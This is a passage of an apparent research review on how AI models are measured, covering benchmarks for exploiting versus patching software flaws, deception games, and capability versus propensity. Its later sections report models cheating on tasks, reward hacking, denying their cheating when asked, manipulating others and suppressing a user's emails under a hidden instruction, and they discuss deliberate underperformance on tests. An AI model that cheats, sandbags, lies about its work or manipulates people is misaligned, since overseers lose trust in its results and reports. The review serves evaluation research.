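| Understand the program | Yes | Yes |
| Find a flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Show that the flaw is real | Yes | Usually |
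| Use the flaw to gain access or take something | Yes | No |
| Fix the cause without breaking the program | No | Yes |
| Find and fix related flaws | No | Yes |

If models differ mainly in how well they find flaws, their attack and defense scores will correlate strongly, even if exploiting a flaw and fixing it require unrelated skills. To test whether those two skills are distinct, evaluators should therefore tell the models where the flaw is.

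Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. In *CyberBinGym*, the strongest agent identified the flaw in 88% of tasks but exploited it in only 20%. In *ExploitBench*, Lee (2026) likewise found that eight publicly available models routinely triggered a crash but did not routinely gain full control of the program. Finding a flaw is therefore not enough to exploit it, but these gaps don't show that exploitation is a separate ability, because it may just be the harder step.

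Defense also has a difficult final step, but success at it is harder to measure than in offense. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that running an attack shows whether it works, while a patch that blocks one attack may leave variants open or disable a useful feature.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. The top three passed more than 97% when the only check was whether the original crash had stopped. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw, and to about half when the program also had to keep working correctly.

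Scores above 97% leave almost no room for the best models to differ, so they could hide a real relationship with attack skill. A benchmark can reach this point quickly. The best agents tested in *SEC-bench* (2025) succeeded on at most 34% of its patching tasks, while Shen and colleagues report 97.3% for a recent agent using GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that about a quarter of agents' patches there closely resembled the developers' original fixes, so some of the scores may reflect memory rather than skill at repair.

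### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on the same 40 flaws in real software. For the exploitation and patching tasks, the agents received details of the flaw, which removed most of the work of finding it. They had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
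| Codex CLI, o3-high | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Across all eight agents, exploitation and patching correlate at 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.76. Among the five custom agents, which used the same basic software, the correlation is 0.80, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.99. Neither result shows whether the abilities are distinct, but the difference between them suggests a method effect.

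The first three agents are commercial coding products with special tools for reading and editing files. They patched 89% of the flaws on average, compared with 48% for the custom agents, but the two groups were about equally good at exploiting them. The model o3-high patched 35% of the flaws when run as a custom agent and 90% when run in Codex CLI. Zhang and colleagues describe the commercial agents as "more capable at defense" and suggest that the file tools may be the reason.

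Tools can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched more flaws but exploited fewer than the custom agent running the same model in extended reasoning mode. The difference in exploitation was only 4 flaws out of 40, so it could easily be chance. Even if it held up, the reasoning mode and the tools would be more likely explanations than two separate abilities in the model.

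Refusals complicate the comparison too. The two Codex CLI agents refused 14.1% and 11.2% of the time, while the custom agent with o3-high refused 0.37%. If more of the refusals were on attack tasks, an agent would look better at defense than at attack when it was only less willing to attack.

The benchmark also tested whether agents could find flaws without being told about them, but no agent found more than 5 of the 40. Scores that low are weak evidence of which agents are better.

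### When the test includes finding the flaw

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested patching with two kinds of task. In one, agents received an input that triggered a flaw and a record of the resulting crash. In the other, they had to find a flaw, prove it was real and then fix it. Five combinations of model and software attempted 615 tasks of each kind.

| Agent | Found a flaw | Patched a given flaw | Found and patched a flaw |
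|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9% | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1% | 77.4% | 10.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3% | 68.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 30.2% | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 29.6% | 77.6% | 22.6% |

Finding flaws correlates at −0.07 with patching flaws that the agent is given, but at 0.98 with the combined task of finding and patching them. The second correlation is high partly because an agent cannot pass the combined task without finding a flaw. A researcher who called both patching scores "defense" could therefore report that finding flaws is unrelated to defense or almost the same as it, depending on which score they used. With only five agents, the interval around −0.07 runs from −0.90 to 0.87, so the low correlation is very weak evidence that finding and patching are distinct.

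With a budget of $10 per attempt, GPT-5.2-Codex found more flaws than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 was much better at patching flaws it was given. This looks like a double dissociation, but the budget may explain the difference in finding flaws. Opus 4.5 was expensive enough that over half of its runs hit the limit. Without the limit, it found and patched a flaw in 34.1% of tasks, so it must have found flaws in at least that many, which is more than GPT-5.2-Codex managed within the budget. Shi and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5.2-Codex without the limit, so it remains unclear which model is better at finding flaws.

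Among three newer models tested on a larger set of 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 was best at both finding and patching flaws. Removing the budget raised Opus 4.6's score for finding flaws from 39.7% to 66.3%, but raised its patching score only from 84.1% to 85.8%. A budget can therefore change one score far more than the other without changing the model's abilities.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, compared finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They conclude that a model's rank on one task does not predict its performance on the other. The published scores on the two tasks for 15 configurations have a correlation of 0.04, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.54.

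Those configurations include only eight models, some with several settings. Averaging the settings for each model gives a correlation of 0.22, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.80, and leaving out Opus 4.6 lowers it to −0.34. The exploitation scores are also noisy because they come from just 16 tasks. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 16.7% to 37.5% depending on how much it reasoned before acting, and it was highest at the lowest reasoning setting.

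Peng and colleagues left out patching because earlier results suggested it was easy once an agent had found the flaw. GPT-5.2 had patched 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Their study therefore compares finding the flaw, which attackers and defenders both do, with carrying out the complete attack, so even a precisely measured correlation of zero would not have shown that defense is a separate skill.

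### Does a defender need to know how to attack?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need AI systems that can attack. They say AI makes each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. Refusals and other safeguards cannot stop attackers who control their own copies of a model. Existing defensive tools can find flaws but are poor at predicting how attackers will exploit them. They conclude that defenders should let AI agents attack replicas of their systems in isolated environments, then fix the flaws the agents find.

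If this is right, knowledge gained from attacking helps with defense, but the same model doesn't need to have both abilities. Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping the attacking agents isolated and using their findings to develop "defensive-only agents", which would detect, diagnose and repair flaws. This plan assumes that a model can learn from attacks how to defend without also learning how to attack.

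It may be possible to build an agent that can defend but can't carry out the last steps of an attack. But detection and diagnosis are useful to attackers too, so such an agent might still do much of an attacker's work. The paper argues for a policy and reports no experiment testing whether the abilities can be separated.

Researchers could train some copies of one model to repair known software flaws, some to exploit known flaws in an isolated environment, and some on unrelated programming, then test every copy on both tasks with the same tools and budget. If repair training clearly improved repair but left exploitation almost unchanged, that would be evidence of a separable defensive skill. If exploitation training also improved repair, that would support the view that learning to attack helps a model defend.

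A comparison across existing models would need at least two different tests of repair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' benchmark could be one if the models also received the location of each flaw. Its rankings of 11 agents on public and private tasks are fairly consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but it has no attack test to compare those rankings with.

General capability could still produce a strong correlation between offense and defense. Larger models generally did better on *DefenderBench* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity tasks that includes breaking into networks and other security work.

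### Deceiving and detecting deception

Social deduction games offer a similar comparison outside cybersecurity. In these games, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. *WOLF* (2025) summarizes several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at recognizing lies. These studies again compare averages, and the difference may just mean that picking one liar from a group is harder than telling a lie that the group believes.

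*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) tested eight models in 640 games modeled on Among Us. In each game, one impostor tried to eliminate four crewmates, who had tasks to complete. Every model played 80 games in each role, including games against itself, so all the models faced the same set of opponents. This avoids the bias in Sakhawat and Sadab's persuasion tournament.

Crewmates won 60.6% of the games. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best impostor, with 41 wins out of 80, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best crewmate, with 64 out of 80. Different models came first in the two roles, which would often happen even if deception and detection were closely related. Haiku's lead as impostor may also be luck. If all eight models had been equally good impostors, the chance that at least one would win 41 or more games would have been about one in seven.

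The crewmates' results also reflect more than detection, because crewmates could win by finishing their tasks or by surviving until the game reached its round limit. GPT-4o's games as impostor often reached that limit, so its opponents could win without identifying it. Idziejczak and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o won few games as a crewmate because it was the easiest model to deceive, but it may have been slow at the tasks. A better measure of detection would be how often crewmates voted for the impostor rather than an innocent player.

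*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) isolates deception more directly, using the game Mafia. A separate model reads a transcript and tries to name the two players who are secretly working together, and less accurate guesses count as better deception. This allows a comparison of AI and human players, because the same detector judges both. It cannot show whether deceiving and detecting are separate abilities, because it measures deception only by the detector's failures. To test whether they are separate, each model would have to deceive a fixed set of detectors and, separately, judge a fixed set of transcripts that includes both liars and honest players.

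## Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Because they differ by definition, no correlation could show that they are the same. Even if the most capable models in a cohort were always the most cautious, caution would still be a tendency, not an ability.

Most scores reflect both capability and propensity, so it is an open question whether a given set of scores separates the two. An evaluator who mistakes low propensity for inability may approve a model that becomes dangerous once someone raises that propensity.

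### Trying and succeeding

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, may have refused, or may have deliberately underperformed. If a model cannot succeed without trying, then

observed success rate = chance of trying × chance of success when trying

Two invented models each attempt the same 100 tasks and get the same score for opposite reasons.

| Model | Tasks tried | Tasks completed | Success when trying | Observed success |
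|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |

If someone found a way to make both models always try, A would still score 40%, but B might score 80%. The observed rate describes how the models normally behave, while the success rate when trying is a better guide to what a determined user could get from them.

Using that 80% as B's success rate on all 100 tasks means assuming that the tasks B declined were no harder than the ones it tried. If B tried only the easy tasks, it might fail most of the others. The data show only that B can complete between 40 and 90 of the 100 tasks.

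GPT-5.6 Sol resembled model B when asked to persuade another model of false facts. It argued for the false claim in 36% of its paragraphs, and 91% of those paragraphs succeeded. If the other paragraphs never succeeded, its observed success rate was about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). Across the 15 models that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested, the more capable ones declined this task more often (rank correlation 0.76). General capability therefore correlated negatively with the raw score (−0.57), although the more capable models did better when they argued as asked. Developers can get closer to measuring ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training.

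How likely a model is to try something also depends on whether it is asked to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often models use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, separately from whether they change anyone's mind. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained such techniques when the instructions explicitly called for them, compared with 8.8% when the instructions did not. The 8.8% figure is closer to a measure of propensity, because the 30.3% figure also reflects how readily the models follow instructions.

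Deliberate underperformance is harder to separate from inability. If a model holds back while appearing to try, evaluators would count it as a real attempt and underestimate how often the model succeeds when it tries. Only a success shows whether a model has an ability, so evaluators can test it under several conditions and treat the best well-replicated result as a minimum estimate of its ability.

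Scores below chance are another warning sign. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A model that gets only 10 right is probably avoiding the correct answers, which requires knowing at least some of them. But a model that got about 25 right on purpose would look the same as one that was guessing.

### Telling cases apart and leaning one way

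Some tests require a model to treat two kinds of case differently, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the model's ability to tell the cases apart and its readiness to give one of the two responses. The eager and cautious bug-finders differed only in this readiness.

Suppose a model refuses requests in the way that the bug-finders flagged files, with the same kind of bell curves and threshold. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations above average below which a share p of a bell curve lies, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Then

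discrimination = z(harmful refused) − z(harmless refused)

readiness to refuse = ½ × (z(harmful refused) + z(harmless refused))

Discrimination is the difference between the model's average suspicion of harmful requests and its average suspicion of harmless ones, in standard deviations. Readiness is zero when the threshold is halfway between those averages, and positive when the model leans toward refusing. The table applies these formulas to four invented models.

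| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Discrimination | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| D | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| E | 99% | 60% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| F | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.00 |

E would rank first on a benchmark of harmful requests alone, although it is the worst at telling the two kinds of request apart. C and D are equally good at telling them apart but are biased in opposite directions. Only F is clearly better at it.

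If suspicion varies more among harmful requests than among harmless ones, the discrimination score changes with the refusal threshold even when the model's ability stays the same. Evaluators can check for this by telling the model to be more or less cautious and seeing whether the score stays roughly the same. The formulas also fail when a model refuses all or none of the harmful requests, or all or none of the harmless ones, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite.

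### Too little or too much

More of a capability should never make a model worse at a task that requires it, whereas a propensity can hurt performance by being either too strong or too weak. For example, a model that takes too many or too few risks will make bad investments.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this difference into a formula. They start from a version of the S-shaped curve that Desai and colleagues used to predict right answers:

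chance of success = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and a sets how steep the curve is. For a propensity, each task has a lower and an upper limit, and

chance of success = A × σ(a × (propensity − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − propensity))

The first σ term is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The multiplier A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curve steeper for narrow bands by replacing a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the band's width. This keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the second term is always 1 and the formula becomes the one for capability.

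For example, a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best, with an average payoff of $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, the paper gives this question a band from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model at −1 would always choose correctly. A model at either limit would choose correctly about 54% of the time, and one a level outside the band about 17% of the time.

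Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- introversion or extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge

For each, the researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions easy enough that a model should rarely get one wrong for lack of capability. GPT-4.1 assigned a band to each question. The researchers then found the propensity that best explained which questions a model got right.

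They tested 12 models with instructions that pushed each propensity to one of seven levels, from −3 to 3. For most models and propensities, the estimated propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. This is good evidence that the method detects changes in behavior within one model. But the exceptions are ambiguous. Llama 3.2 still tended not to answer beyond its knowledge when the instructions encouraged it to, and the paper notes that this could be real resistance or an inability to follow the instructions.

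The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about short texts, and the texts did not answer half of them. One classifier received ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and a second version also received the bands for propensities. The researchers measured accuracy as Desai and colleagues did, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Under neutral instructions, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average accuracy of the predictions from 0.673 to 0.689, and adding all four propensities raised it to 0.693.

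On six other benchmarks, with three propensities, accuracy rose by only 0.0015 (p = 0.38) when the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, accuracy rose by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

These gains are small, and they are weaker evidence about models' propensities than they appear, because the added information describes the questions, not the models. In the set of 360, a rating of how strongly a question encourages a model to answer beyond its knowledge may mostly identify the questions that the text does not answer. That rating would help prediction even if all the models had the same propensity. A stronger test would use each model's measured propensity to predict how it differs from an equally capable model on new tasks.

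*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities in five groups, called survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The battery has 8,376 questions but does not yet measure any model's propensities. As a check, GPT-5.1 assigned each question a band without seeing the one intended by GPT-4o, which wrote the questions. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level can matter because each question is meant to separate two neighboring levels.

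The battery also needs evidence of discriminant validity. It treats the need for achievement and the value placed on achievement as separate, though Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction may not hold for AI systems. GPT-5.1 judged each question only against the propensity it was written for, so the check could not show whether a question also measures any of the other 27 propensities.

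Asking models to describe their own tendencies is not a reliable way to measure them. Contreras ranked 25 models using general statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies, and the two sets of rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Comparable models, different tendencies

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, directly measured how often recent models try to argue for harmful positions when asked, on topics such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. All three companies' models can write persuasive text, so the difference is very unlikely to reflect persuasive ability. But harmful requests alone cannot show whether Gemini was worse at recognizing harm or more willing to comply despite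 recognizing it.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes some rates from the tracker and others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

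| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which suggests that developers' training choices matter. But cheating rates can also reflect capability. Suppose two models each cheat on half of the tasks they cannot complete honestly. If one can honestly complete 98% of the tasks and the other 40%, the first will cheat in 1% of runs and the second in 30%, although their propensity to cheat when stuck is the same. Testing models on tasks that none of them can complete honestly would remove this difference.

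The UK AI Security Institute found a narrower range when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 3.1 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than one. The institute attributes the cheating largely to how developers train their models, not just to capability.

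*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers 13 models using software tools. Their rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% to 13.9% and differed sharply with the style of training that followed their initial training on text.

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates a propensity (honesty) from a capability (accuracy) by measuring both on the same questions. The researchers ask a model about a fact in neutral terms to learn what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief. A model that states its false belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that only checked whether statements were true would have mixed the two trends.

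The UK institute's results from July 2026 suggest that honesty remains a problem in newer models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute had records of what the models did, but a denial is a lie only if the model recognized its behavior as cheating. To find out, researchers would need to ask a neutral question about what the model believed it had done, as in MASK.

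### Is there a stable tendency to manipulate?

A model's cheating rate or willingness to manipulate may depend so much on the situation that ranking models by it makes little sense. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in five simulated environments, with instructions that permitted manipulation. The rank correlations between pairs of environments averaged 0.055 and ranged from −0.60 to 0.55, and four of the ten were negative. Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model.

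Six models are too few to show this. A rank correlation among six models is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.89. Averaging ten correlations helps, but they all come from the same six models. If we treat the five environments as five raters of the same six subjects, the standard 95% interval for their average correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.59. Even if the true average were 0.3, six models would produce an average of 0.055 or lower about one time in six.

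The environments also measure different things:

| Environment | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values a resource |
| Debate | Moving jurors toward a false claim |
| Village commons | Keeping tokens instead of sharing them |
| Sales | Giving buyers false or misleading answers |
| Committee | Privately overrating a favored candidate |

The debate score depends on whether the jurors changed their minds, so it measures success at persuasion as well as willingness to mislead. In the village, a model can keep its tokens without deceiving anyone. The correlation was lowest between debate and the village, at −0.60, and also very low between debate and sales, at −0.54. The other eight correlations average 0.21. Low correlations between such different scores may reflect poor convergent validity, as they did for the nine tests of persuasion.

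Rankings are also less informative when scores are near the maximum. When permitted to manipulate in the village, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% of its tokens and Grok 4 kept 96%. Each model played only 18 village games under those instructions, so the order of such models could easily depend on chance.

The study provides better evidence about which situations lead to manipulation. In environments where models could misrepresent facts, such as sales, their behavior depended most on how much they needed to manipulate to succeed. Where they could misrepresent their own intentions or take manipulative actions, instructions and penalties mattered more. Zaman and colleagues preregistered predictions for a sixth environment, in which a model sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction to suppress messages on certain topics. As predicted, the instructions had a larger effect than difficulty (6.1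 times as large). With only six environments, the general pattern is still uncertain (p = 0.106 after allowing for several results from each environment).

Some results also hint at consistency across settings. Llama 3.3 suppressed messages at a rate of about 20% when told never to let a topic affect how it handled a message, while the other models stayed below 6%. In the village, Llama kept 42% of its tokens under instructions that prohibited manipulation. Llama may have a stable tendency to disregard prohibitions, or it may be worse at following them, which would be a difference in capability.

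Other studies also found that an agent's situation strongly affects its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with AI agents based on six models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record of their teammates' work was empty. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that rewording a user's instructions had almost no effect on unauthorized behavior, but that changes relevant to the task had large effects.

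But a tendency can vary with the situation and still be stable enough to compare. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 ranked 15 countries on various traits in several contexts. Changing the context significantly shifted 35.6% of the results, compared with 8.9% for changing the wording. Yet on subjective traits, the rankings from different contexts still had an average correlation of 0.924. The study tested how one model ranks countries, not how models rank against each other, but it shows that a significant effect of context does not rule out a stable preference. Similarly, seeing a teammate cheat might make every model cheat more without changing the models' order.

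Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that how people behave in one situation is a poor guide to how they behave in another. One reply was that an average over many situations can be reliable even when single situations are not. If scores from any two situations correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k of them is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

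With 25 situations, this gives 0.86 if r is 0.2 and 0.59 if r is 0.055. The second figure is too low for comparing similar models, but it is far from zero.

Gray Swan could test whether some models consistently cheat more than others by randomly splitting its 25 scenarios into two halves and correlating its 20 models' average cheating rates across the halves. A high correlation would be evidence of stable differences between models in scenarios like these. Repeating the analysis on tasks that no model can complete honestly would show whether the models differ in their propensity to cheat or in their ability to complete tasks without cheating.
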